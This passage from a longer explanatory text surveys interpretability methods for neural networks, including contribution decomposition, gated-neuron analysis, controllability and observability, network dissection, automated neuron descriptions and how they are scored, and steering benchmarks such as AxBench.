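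A second network predicted the prices of taro, radishes and carrots from the previous 36 months. Its three main groups of units had similar correlations with the three predictions but differed in how they used the inputs. One group relied on seasonal information, with especially high correlations for prices one month, one year, two years and three years earlier, while another used nearly all months about equally.

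A correlation can be zero even when there is an effect, although Watanabe calls these correlations "effects". Over the four input pairs of the exclusive-or network, h1 has a correlation of 0.71 with each input and exactly 0 with the output, but raising h1 by 1 always raises the output by 1. The correlation with the output is 0 because h2 comes on at (1,1) and cancels what h1 adds, so the output is 0 both at (0,0), where h1 is lowest, and at (1,1), where it is highest.

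Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, measure the output side by its rate of change instead. They borrow two terms from neuroscience. A unit's receptive field is its sensitivity to the input, and its projective field is its effect on the output. A unit's contribution combines the two. One simple version is

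contribution = h × ∂y/∂h,

which multiplies the unit's activation by the rate at which the output changes with it. At (1,1) this gives 2 × 1 = 2 for h1 and 1 × (−2) = −2 for h2, and the two add up to the output of 0. The activations show only that both units are on, while the contributions show that they push the output in opposite directions.

In a large network, the rate of change can vary widely from one point to the next. Melander and colleagues therefore mostly use Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the rate over a series of steps from a baseline. They applied it to ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on 50,000 photographs. Their units were channels, which are sets of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of the image. For each photograph, they measured how much each channel contributed to the score of the network's top-ranked class.

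In every layer examined, the contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than the activations were. Channels in early layers tended to raise the winning score in some parts of the photograph and lower it by a similar amount in others. In later layers, a channel's positive and negative contributions were less closely related.

Melander and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on the contributions to find groups of channels that act together. These groups matched image classes better than groups found from activations, especially in intermediate layers, although the training used no class labels. The researchers removed about 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups that best matched the class "black widow". This greatly reduced the network's accuracy on black widows and had little effect on other classes. When they kept only those channels, the network could accurately classify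 only black widows. Across all 1,000 classes, they could eliminate recognition of a class by removing fewer channels if they chose them by contributions instead of activations.

These experiments are good evidence that contributions help find the channels that matter for a class, but weaker evidence about what those channels respond to. A group of channels that matters for "black widow" might respond to thin legs, webs or red markings, and removing it would reduce accuracy in each case. The results also depend on the chosen output, since a channel that mainly affects the second-ranked class could contribute little to the winning score.

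### Comparing what a neuron responds to with what it adds

In a language model, each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers for each word, called the residual stream. In many layers, a neuron takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back to it, so the neuron's input and output weights are directions in the same space. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares these directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

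Suppose the residual stream contains a direction that means "the next word is probably 'review'". When that direction is present, an enrichment neuron adds more of it and a depletion neuron removes some of it.

The neurons in recent models are slightly more complicated because they have two sets of input weights. Their activation is

Swish(g · x) × (w · x),

where x is the residual stream after rescaling, g is the gate weights and w is the other set of input weights. Swish is a smooth function similar to max(0, z), except that it gives small negative values when z is slightly below zero. The neuron adds its output weights, multiplied by this activation, to the residual stream. In a conditional enrichment neuron, the output weights resemble w but not g. For example, the gate might respond when a verb is likely to come next, and only then would the neuron strengthen "review".

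Gerstner and Schütze examined 12 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. In all of them, the median cosine between w and the output weights was positive in early layers and negative at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of the neurons added or removed a direction similar to one they responded to, with a similarity threshold of 0.5. In layers 7 to 11, up to half did. More than 80% of these neurons were of the conditional enrichment type. Very few neurons would pass this threshold by chance, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly always have a cosine close to zero.

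However, the cosines were rarely close to 1, so a typical enrichment neuron adds something related to what it responds to rather than an exact copy. For example, it might respond to "Ireland" and add "Dublin". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that enrichment neurons help the model collect facts about a subject, and that depletion neurons later remove information that the next word doesn't need. They plan to test this by ablation.

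Two directions can be related in meaning even if their cosine is near zero. For example, (1,0) and (0,1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1,1). A neuron's gate and input weights can be two such directions that detect the same concept in different ways. Its activation is strongly positive only if both detect the concept, which makes the neuron more selective. Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron of this kind that promotes "well" after "Oh".

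This frame compares a neuron with the residual stream around it rather than with the network's inputs and outputs. A later layer may remove what an enrichment neuron added. The shift from enrichment to depletion is therefore not evidence for Clancy's signifier divide, which concerns whether a unit is easier to describe by the network's input text or its output words.

### Controllability and observability

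Control engineers call an internal state of a machine controllable if they can reach it with the machine's controls, and observable if they can detect it with its instruments. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, applies controllability and observability to neural networks, treating the inputs as the controls, the outputs as the instruments and the activations of the hidden units as the internal state.

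The method looks at small changes around one particular input. Let B be the matrix of rates at which each hidden unit changes with each input, and C the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each hidden unit. A small change δx in the input then has these approximate effects:

δh = B δx

δy = C δh

Moon measures controllability with the matrix BBᵀ and observability with CᵀC. The diagonal entries of BBᵀ give the squared sensitivity of each unit to the inputs, and those of CᵀC give the squared sensitivity of the outputs to each unit. The eigenvectors of the two matrices' product are directions in the space of hidden activations. The square roots of the product's eigenvalues, called Hankel singular values, measure how strongly each direction carries changes from input to output.

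In the exclusive-or network, the input (1,1) gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 1. Raising either input by 0.1 raises both hidden units by 0.1, so small input changes can only move the hidden units by equal amounts, along the direction (1,1). The output rises by 1 for each unit increase in h1 and falls by 2 for each unit increase in h2. The table compares three directions, using steps of length 1.

| Direction of movement in (h1, h2) | Can a small input change produce it? | Change in output per step |
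|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Yes | −0.71 |
| (2, 1) | No | 0 |
| (1, −1) | No | 2.12 |

Moving along (2,1) has no effect on the output, because the rise in h1 cancels the rise in h2. Moving along (1,−1) has three times as much effect as moving along (1,1), but no input change can produce it, because h1 − h2 is always 1 when the inputs add up to 1 or more. If a researcher sets the units to 2.1 and 0.9, the output becomes 0.3, but no input produces that state.

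An intervention can thus work by putting a network into a state that no input produces. Setting h2 to 0.5 at (1,1), which changes the output from 0 to 1, partly works this way. We can split the change into two steps. First, both units fall by 0.25, which changing the input could also do, and the output rises by 0.25. Then h1 rises by 0.25 and h2 falls by another 0.25, and the output rises by 0.75. Most of the effect therefore comes from a change that the inputs cannot cause, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how the network normally works.

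The product of the two matrices has one nonzero eigenvalue here, 2, with direction (1,1). Changes in the input reach the output along this direction, but the product leaves out (1,−1), which would interest someone choosing an intervention.

Moon also gives each neuron an importance score, based on how much it contributes to each direction and on that direction's Hankel singular value. The two hidden units get the same score at (1,1). They would still get the same score if the output weight of h2 were −200 instead of −2, because the inputs would still move both units equally. The score was meant to combine controllability and observability, but here it doesn't distinguish a unit with a small effect on the output from one with a large effect.

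Deeper networks pose another difficulty, because Moon counts only the last hidden layer as directly observable, although earlier layers affect the output through it. In one example with two hidden layers and weights Moon chose by hand, the neuron most sensitive to the input is in the first layer, so its observability is zero.

The results also depend on the input. At (0.5, 0) the unit h2 is off, and a small change to the inputs leaves it off, so its controllability is 0 instead of 2. Moon similarly found that when neurons in the example networks stopped responding to small changes, the most important direction shifted to other neurons. Those networks have at most six hidden neurons. Applying the method to a language model would require some care, because we can make small changes to the numbers that represent a word but not to the word itself.

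### If the internal coordinates are arbitrary

These measures depend on how the researcher divides the network into units. We can write the exclusive-or output as h1 − 2·h2, or as u − v, where u = h1 − h2 and v = h2. In the first version, both units have a controllability of 2 at (1,1). In the second, u stays at 1 when the inputs change slightly, so its controllability is 0, while that of v is 2. The choice of version changes which units the inputs control, but not the Hankel singular value.

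This leads to a general objection. We can relabel the possible states of any layer in a reversible way and keep the network's outputs the same for every input. To do so, we change the calculation before the layer to produce the new labels, and the calculation after it to first convert them back. If the original labels were arbitrary, a finding about the layer should hold under any such relabelling, including those that stretch or bend the space of activations.

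Very few findings would meet this requirement. Near any one point, a smooth function from one layer to the next behaves like a matrix of rates of change. Relabelling the two layers multiplies this matrix on the left and right by invertible matrices, and the right choice of these can turn it into any other matrix of the same size and rank. The only local property that survives is therefore the rank, which is the number of independent directions of change that the function preserves. If a layer of 512 numbers affects the next layer only through a summary of 22 numbers, this remains true under any relabelling, but it gives no reason to call one of the 22 numbers "curves" and another "blue".

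Relabelling preserves slightly more when we consider all the states of a layer together. For example, if a function sends three of five values to one result and two to another, no relabelling can turn it into a function that sends four values to one result and one to another. For continuous quantities, relabelling similarly preserves the overall shape of a set of states with the same result, so a loop cannot become two separate pieces.

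Sparsity, however, depends on the choice of coordinates. We can always find coordinates in which each part of a layer affects only a few parts of the next, so we learn little from finding such a pattern unless we have a reason to prefer those coordinates. This matters for methods that search for sparse descriptions.

Whatever labels we use, the hidden layer of the exclusive-or network depends on the inputs only through their sum, so (0,1) and (1,0) lead to the same hidden state. This is an important part of how the network works, but it doesn't tell us what h1 does.

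Several reasons favour allowing less freedom. The function max(0, z) acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status that most mixtures of neurons lack. In many networks of this type, the behaviour determines the weights except for the order and scale of the neurons. The exceptions are networks that could do the same job with fewer neurons. Trained networks may be close to this, since engineers can often remove many of their neurons with little loss. The argument also rules out only relabellings that mix or rotate the neurons, and someone who allows curved relabellings can still reject it.

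Even a change of scale affects some measures. If we double the input weights of h1, double its activations and halve its output weight, the exclusive-or network gives the same outputs. The last column of the table shows the results for h1 after this change.

| Measure | h1 | h2 | h1 at double scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with each input | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Correlation with the output | 0 | −0.58 | 0 |
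| Contribution at (1,1) | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Controllability at (1,1) | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Observability at (1,1) | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

Correlations and contributions stay the same, as do cosines, which don't depend on the lengths of the weight vectors. Controllability and observability change, so comparing them between neurons means little unless something fixes the scale.

The data can also supply a preferred frame, because many networks preserve the spatial arrangement of pixels or the order of words in their internal layers. But using these relations brings in what people already knew about the data, when the aim was to find out what the network had learned. Researchers can also prefer coordinates that stay much the same under small weight changes that preserve the network's behaviour, or measure the size of an internal change by how much it changes the outputs.

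### From a frame to a description

Even the effect of removing a unit depends on the frame. At (1,1), removing h2 while holding h1 at 2 gives an output of 2. But if the units are u and v, removing v while holding u at 1 gives an output of 1. Both experiments remove the same quantity, since v is another name for h2, but they hold different quantities fixed. Each frame therefore tests the statement "removing 'both on' leaves 'either input is on'" with a different experiment, and the network's output shows that the statement is false in the first frame and true in the second.

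A description based on a frame can still be wrong. Gerstner and Schütze studied a neuron in the model OLMo-7B that has the weights of a depletion neuron for the word "again". After the word "once", when "again" is a plausible next word, this neuron can make "again" more likely rather than less. Its gate is then slightly below zero, so Swish gives a small negative value, which reverses the direction of the neuron's output. The obvious description, that the neuron makes "again" less likely whenever that word is a candidate, fails on these inputs even though the cosines are correct. Gerstner and Schütze discovered this by looking at the neuron's activations on a sample of 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) from the model's training data.

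## Prediction tests: do descriptions foretell when a unit is active and what it does?

An early way to label the units of an image network in bulk was to compare where in a photograph each unit is active with what the photograph shows there. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, call this network dissection and apply it to a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and ski resorts. Each unit produces a grid of activations, one for each region of the photograph.

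For each unit, they found the level that its activation exceeds at only 1% of positions, and counted the unit as active above that level. A second network marked which pixels showed each of 1,825 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. Bau and colleagues then labelled the unit with the concept that had the highest overlap score:

IoU = (area where the unit is active and the concept is present) / (area where at least one of these is true)

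IoU is short for "intersection over union". If a unit is active on 100 pixels, aeroplanes cover 100 pixels, and 50 pixels are in both areas, the score is 50/150, or one third.

The last layer of this kind has 512 units. Its labels covered 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, counting only units that scored at least 4%. This threshold is low, and even the aeroplane unit scored only 9%. But when Bau and colleagues used this unit alone to pick out aeroplanes in a different collection of photographs, its balanced accuracy was 85.6%, even though the network had never been given labels for aeroplanes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on aeroplanes and on everything else, so guessing gives 50%.

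Bau and colleagues then switched units off. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts had the labels "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree".

| Units removed from the layer | Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

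Removing the 20 units lowered the network's accuracy over all 365 scenes only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%. However, Bau and colleagues chose these units by their effect and looked at the labels afterwards. A unit labelled "snow" might respond to any large white area, and removing it would do the same damage.

In a network that generates pictures of churches, they chose units by label, which tested the labels more directly. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees cut the number of tree pixels in 10,000 pictures by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and walls appeared where trees had hidden them. Switching on 20 "door" units added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky, so the label predicted the effect only where a door would fit.

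### Simulation scores

Network dissection can only choose labels from a fixed list. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write its own descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain, the method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 sees excerpts of text on which a neuron was highly active, with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short description.
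2. Another copy of GPT-4 sees the description and some excerpts without activations, and guesses the neuron's activation at each token.
3. The researchers calculate the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

If a is the real activation at a token, s is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages over all tokens, the score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)²).

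A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and a score near 0 means they have little or no linear relation. Doubling every guess leaves the score unchanged, so the description doesn't have to predict the activations' absolute size.

Most neurons scored poorly. OpenAI's announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, while Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, and scores were lower for larger models. In one layer where neurons averaged 0.147, the researchers searched for directions that were easier to describe, and these averaged 0.718. However, the search adjusted each direction to raise the same score, so the improvement may not extend to other tests.

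The choice of excerpts also affects the score. Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of text may contain no activity to predict. Researchers therefore often mix random excerpts with those on which the neuron was most active. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". Suppose a text of 1,000 words contains ten such cases and 30 other uses of "stop". If the feature is either on or off, the description "the word 'stop'" has a correlation of only 0.49 with its activity, because it wrongly predicts activity on the 30 other uses. The usual mixture would probably include none of those uses, so the same description could score a perfect 1.

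*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* checks 18 scoring methods for this kind of fault. It starts with correct labels for which inputs contain a concept, then either deletes half the labels at random, as though the description were too narrow, or adds the same number again to random inputs, as though it were too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Correlation over an ordinary sample fell in both cases for more than 99% of neurons. Correlation over a mixture of top and random excerpts fell for only 60% of neurons when labels were added. Five methods passed both checks, including ordinary correlation and the overlap score from network dissection.

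### False alarms, misses and causal effects

Huang and colleagues measured the two kinds of error separately. Their 300 high-scoring descriptions had a precision of 0.64 (the share of predicted activations that occur) and a recall of 0.50 (the share of real activations that the description predicts). The F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), averaged 0.56 for these descriptions and zero for descriptions paired with random neurons, so the descriptions did contain real information.

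The errors were often strange. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week was not active on "Thursday" in one sentence, but was active in a sentence about Philadelphia. The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation scores. All 300 descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8, and such a narrow range can hide a relationship. Still, the simulation scores did not help identify the best of these descriptions.

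Some descriptions were also too vague to test precisely. More than 30% of the full set contained the phrase "related to". One typical description, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves unclear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better for writing descriptions, since its expressions have exact meanings.

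Their patching tests used groups of neurons with similar descriptions, such as those about numbers or places. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. The researchers compared three ways to choose the neurons:

- at random;
- by GPT-4's descriptions and their scores;
- by how closely the neurons' activations tracked the concept on the test inputs.

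Choosing neurons by description worked about as well as choosing at random, except for numbers, where it did somewhat better. Choosing by measured activity worked far better than either. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the concept most closely accounted for 80% of the causal effect. This suggests that the descriptions were partly at fault, since the activations were a good guide to which neurons mattered. But 20% of a layer is still hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task where changing one neuron was enough to change the answer.

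### Scoring inputs and outputs separately

Simulation scores measure only how well a description predicts a neuron's activity, so they can miss the neuron's effect on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* scores each description separately on inputs and outputs.

For the input score, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The researchers record the feature's highest activation in each sentence, and the description passes if the average for the first five is higher than the average for the second five. The test is lenient because a tiny difference is enough. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* points out that tests on generated inputs also favour narrow descriptions. If a unit responds to all pets and the description is "dogs", every sentence about dogs will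 activate it, and there will be no sentence about cats to show that it responds to them too.

For the output score, the researchers amplify the feature at four strengths while the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", which produces 12 short texts. They do the same with two other random features. A judge, GPT-4o mini, then reads the description and picks the set of texts that matches it. It would be right a third of the time by guessing. The judge only has to tell the feature from two random ones, so the descriptions "war" and "trade war" might both pass for the same feature.

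The usual way to write a description is from the excerpts that most activate the feature. The study compares this with two methods that use the feature's effect on the output:

- **VocabProj** multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each word. A language model then writes a description from the words with the highest and lowest scores.
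- **TokenChange** runs the model on 32 random prompts, with and without amplifying the feature, and lists the words whose scores changed most.

The researchers tested about 12,000 features and neurons in four models. Descriptions from activating excerpts usually did better on the input score, while the other two methods did better on the output score, often by large margins of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. The advantage on the output score is partly because the words a feature promotes are likely to appear in the text the judge reads, but it also shows that the usual excerpt-based method leaves out information about effects. In nearly every comparison, combining all three kinds of evidence did better on both scores than any one method. For features in Gemma-2, the gain over the best single method was 6 to 10 points.

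One feature was active in sentences about competition in finance and business, and amplifying it produced text about war. Both descriptions are needed to see that the feature promotes the idea of war in commercial and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". The researchers compared the input and output descriptions of 100 features that passed both tests. In 41% the descriptions were similar, and in 23% they described different aspects that made sense together. In another 23% the output description was a more general version of the input one, and in 13% the two had no clear connection.

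Output descriptions also helped to find inputs for "dead" features, which had never been active on the text used to study them. In some of Gemma-2's sparse autoencoders, up to 29% of features were dead. The researchers tested 1,850 of them, each with 1,600 prompts built from the words and descriptions that VocabProj and TokenChange produced. This activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in the layers' own neurons. In 73% of the successful cases, a prompt with a single word after the start-of-text marker was enough. Many of these features were therefore not really dead. The results are weaker evidence that the descriptions were right, because each feature was tested with so many prompts.

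### Finding out how a description fails

A description can fail because it is too vague, because it misses part of what activates the unit, or because the unit doesn't affect the output as described. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four measures to distinguish such cases.

**Clarity** is high if someone could use the description to write text that activates the unit. A language model writes such texts, and researchers compare the unit's activations on them with those on random texts. If p is the chance that a written text activates the unit more strongly than a random one, the score is |2p − 1|, so a p of 0.9 gives a clarity of 0.8. A unit also scores high if its activation is consistently lower when the concept is present.

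**Responsiveness** applies the same formula to natural text. A language model rates whether each text contains the concept, and the researchers discard the doubtful cases.

**Purity** measures whether the strongest activations happen only when the concept is present. The researchers rank the natural texts by activation and calculate average precision. For each text containing the concept, they find the share of texts ranked at or above it that also contain the concept, then average these shares. Suppose ten texts contain the concept and 990 do not, and 40 of the 990 activate the unit more strongly than any of the ten. The ten still rank above the other 950, so responsiveness is 0.92. But purity is only 0.12, because most of the strongest activations come from unrelated texts.

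**Faithfulness** measures whether changing the unit's activation makes the model write about the concept. The researchers multiply the activation by several factors and record the share of continuations that mention the concept for each. If R₀ is the share with the unit switched off and R is the highest share across the factors, the score is (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀), or zero if R is below R₀. For example, if the share rises from 10% to 28%, faithfulness is 0.2.

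One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Texts that strongly activated the feature contained the word, so the description scored high on responsiveness and purity. It scored low on clarity because a writer given the word "belt" would produce sentences about clothing.

Puri and colleagues applied the measures to 1,000 neurons in one layer of Gemma-2 and 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder for the same layer.

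| Measure | Neurons | Sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Responsiveness | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Purity | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Faithfulness | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Features responded more exclusively to one concept, as their designers intended, but were harder to describe precisely. Enlarging the dictionary from 16,000 to 65,000 features made this worse, lowering clarity from 0.57 to 0.46. Faithfulness scores were low, meaning that even the best setting rarely made the model write about the described concept. Descriptions based on the words a feature promotes scored higher on faithfulness, at 0.29 against 0.21 for three other methods, but had the lowest clarity of the four.

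Faithfulness does not measure whether the altered text still makes sense, and it cannot detect a unit that suppresses a concept. A high simulation score does not rule out problems either. Among neurons sampled from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top 10% by simulation score had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest, and worse purity.

### Scores earned without reading the description

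Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, sort tests of descriptions into five families: simulation, input-based tests, output-based tests, comparison of a description's wording with a known correct answer, and human judgement. The comparison is possible only for units whose meaning researchers already know. Feldhus and Kopf object that a simulation score depends on a second language model that is itself hard to understand, so a high score may reflect that model's skill at spotting patterns rather than the quality of the description.

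*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tests whether the way researchers build test items gives away the answers. One test it examines is "fuzzing", from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). A language model reads a description and an excerpt with some words marked, then judges whether the marked words fit the description. In half the excerpts, the marked words activated the feature, and in the other half, the feature was inactive and a program placed the marks.

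In 1,001 stored runs for GPT-2 small, the program put an average of 3.6 marks in the inactive excerpts and 1.9 in the active ones. Chen wrote a rule that counts the marks and ignores the text and the description. Its balanced accuracy was 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models. The rule had an advantage because it could use the number of marks in the inactive excerpts, but a version without that information still got 90.2% on 500 further features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

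This doesn't prove that the language models used the shortcut. When Chen gave both kinds of excerpt the same distribution of marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but one of the original language models scored almost exactly the same as before. Chen also didn't find that the shortcuts changed which features ranked highest. But they do make the absolute scores less convincing, because a fuzzing score of 84% is lower than the score from counting marks.

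A useful control is to repeat the test with the wrong descriptions. On excerpts that Chen had cut to remove clues about position, a commercial model called Jev predicted activations with an average correlation of 0.331. With shuffled descriptions, the correlation fell to 0.013, so the score depended on the content of the descriptions.

Even a description that passes this control may reveal little about what the network learned in training. Chen cites two other studies from 2026 in which sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, or with random feature directions, scored nearly as well as trained ones. A random network can contain a unit that happens to respond to certain words, and a description of that unit can be accurate even though the network has learned nothing.

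Other recent methods make guessing harder or require more of the description. In one test from *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model sees ten excerpts, each of which strongly activated some neuron, and has to pick the five that strongly activated the neuron described. In another, it picks the right description from ten. *ADAG* (2026) uses one description for the text that activates a neuron and another for the continuations that the neuron promotes or suppresses.

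NLA, the method that describes whole activations in words, has a test built into its training. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains that a second language model tries to reconstruct each activation from its description alone. In large models, the reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. But the descriptions also contain false claims about the text the model was reading, and these do not become rarer with training. So a description can contain enough information to recover most of an activation even when some of its statements are wrong.

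### People as predictors

Descriptions are meant for people, but researchers more often ask people to judge a description than to use it. In a typical study, raters see the images that most activate a unit and say whether the description fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* shows that this measures only recall. If a unit responds to dogs and cats, "animal" fits every image the raters see and gets the same perfect score as "pet".

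In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people examples of what strongly activated a unit, then asked them which of two new photographs would activate it more. Some participants saw natural photographs as examples, and others saw synthetic images that a computer had optimised to activate the unit as much as possible. People chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% of the time with synthetic images, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary photographs therefore helped more than the synthetic images, which researchers had considered a special view into the network.

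Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to predict a model's outputs, rather than a unit's activity, before and after seeing explanations of its decisions. Seeing the explanations clearly improved predictions in very few cases, and people's ratings did not predict how much the explanations helped. People's approval of a description is therefore weak evidence that it will be useful to them.

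Human tests are still less common in this field than in related ones. Feldhus and Kopf suggest this is because they are expensive, because it is hard to say what a unit with several meanings does, and because researchers have mostly written explanations for other experts. Some researchers now use a language model in place of the human predictor. This is cheaper, but a language model may understand a description that a person could not use, or the reverse.

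### When a correlate predicts as well as the cause

A description can predict a unit's activity well without naming what activates it. Suppose a unit responds to snow, and in the test photographs 95% of snowy scenes contain mountains and 95% of mountain scenes contain snow. The label "mountain" would have a precision and recall of 95%. Photographs of mountains in summer would expose the mistake, but only if someone thought to include them. OpenAI acknowledges that its descriptions may fail on unfamiliar text because they describe a correlation and not the mechanism behind it.

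Measuring a unit's activations cannot settle what it does to the output, whatever inputs are used. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word should begin with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences, and its activations would be the same in either case. Raising its activation in the middle of a sentence could help to distinguish the two. If the neuron signals a capital letter, the probability of one should rise immediately. If it helps with counting, the effect might not appear until the model has to output the number of sentences so far.

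## Steering tests against prompting and other baselines

To run a steering test, researchers pick a concept, such as baseball, and look for a feature whose description matches it. They give the model an unrelated instruction, such as "Write a poem", and add a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. A judge, usually another language model, scores the text on whether it contains the concept, is fluent and still follows the instruction. The researchers try several multiples and compare the best result with those of simpler methods, such as asking for a poem about baseball.

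The basic operation is

h′ = h + αv,

where h is the activations at one layer for one token, v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the strength. Some methods do this at one layer and others at every layer. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, added a separate vector at each layer and steered models towards Shakespearean English, particular programming languages and even two concepts at once. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can also fix a feature's strength at a chosen value and rebuild the activations from the edited list of features.

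The value of α must be large enough to change the model's choice of words, but not so large that the added direction overwhelms everything else. Most language models rescale the activations to a standard length before each layer uses them, so making one direction stronger makes the rest weaker. Suppose h has length 10 and v is perpendicular to it. After rescaling, the original content keeps 71% of its size when α is 10, but only 32% when α is 30. That content includes the question and the grammar of the sentence so far. A large α also gives the later layers activations unlike any that occurred in training.

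Bhalla and colleagues give examples for the concept "yoga". With a moderate edit, Gemma-2-2B continued a sentence about an upcoming vacation with a trip to Costa Rica and the yoga retreats there. A stronger edit of the same kind produced the word "yoga" over and over. Strong edits made with a probe also produced endless repetition, but of a phrase unrelated to yoga.

### Four methods in a common form

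Researchers designed many interpretability methods for reading activations and never said how to change them. Bhalla and colleagues therefore put four methods into a common form. An encoder turns the activations x into a list of readable quantities z, someone edits the list, and a decoder turns it back into activations:

z = σ(xD), z′ = Edit(z), x̂′ = z′D⁻¹

Here D is a matrix of directions, D⁻¹ is its exact or approximate inverse, and σ is a simple function that often leaves its input unchanged.

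| Method | What each entry of z stands for | How an edit gets back into the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | One token of the vocabulary, scored with the matrix the model uses for its final output | Approximate inverse of that matrix |
| Tuned lens | The same, after a learned adjustment for the layer | Approximate inverse of the adjusted matrix |
| Sparse autoencoder | One learned feature, which people or a language model label afterwards | The autoencoder's own decoder |
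| Probe | One property, learned from labelled examples | The probe's weights, added directly to x |

For the first three methods, they set the chosen entry to a multiple of the largest entry in the list, which makes it dominant. The same multiple can produce a much larger change with one method than with another, so they compared methods by the relative size of the change, ‖x̂′ − x‖/‖x‖.

The tests covered ten simple topics, including coffee, chess and San Francisco, on 210 open-ended prompts in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The first measure, the intervention success rate, is the share of 30-token continuations that contain the chosen word or phrase. The second is how coherent the text remains at a given success rate. Another language model rated coherence, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94.

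The two lenses generally did best, succeeding in about 50% to 60% of cases while the text stayed roughly as coherent as normal. Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits. Only ReFT-r1, a method that trains directions specifically for steering, could compete with the lenses, and Bhalla and colleagues could test it only on Gemma-2-2B. Asking the model to talk about the topic beat every one of these methods in the three models that could follow instructions.

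The measure suits the lenses because it tests for the same word whose score they raise. The logit lens could not steer a model into French, since no single token stands for the language. For French, religious language and gendered language, no internal method was consistently best, and prompting usually did better. Bhalla and colleagues blame the poor results of sparse autoencoders mainly on bad labels. For example, a feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes turned out to represent beans, so raising it produced mentions of coffee only some of the time.

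### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts are existing labels of sparse autoencoder features, so the benchmark directly tests whether those labels are useful. For the methods that need training, a language model generated 72 responses containing each concept, and the researchers added 72 ordinary responses.

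The detection task is to tell texts that contain a concept from texts that do not, including some that use a related word in another sense. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the steering task, the model answers everyday instructions while a method pushes it towards the concept. A judge gives 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f), and the overall score is

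3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f).

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions, then used the best strength on five other instructions.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that learns edits to activations) | – | 0.741 |
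| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning that adds a small set of weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
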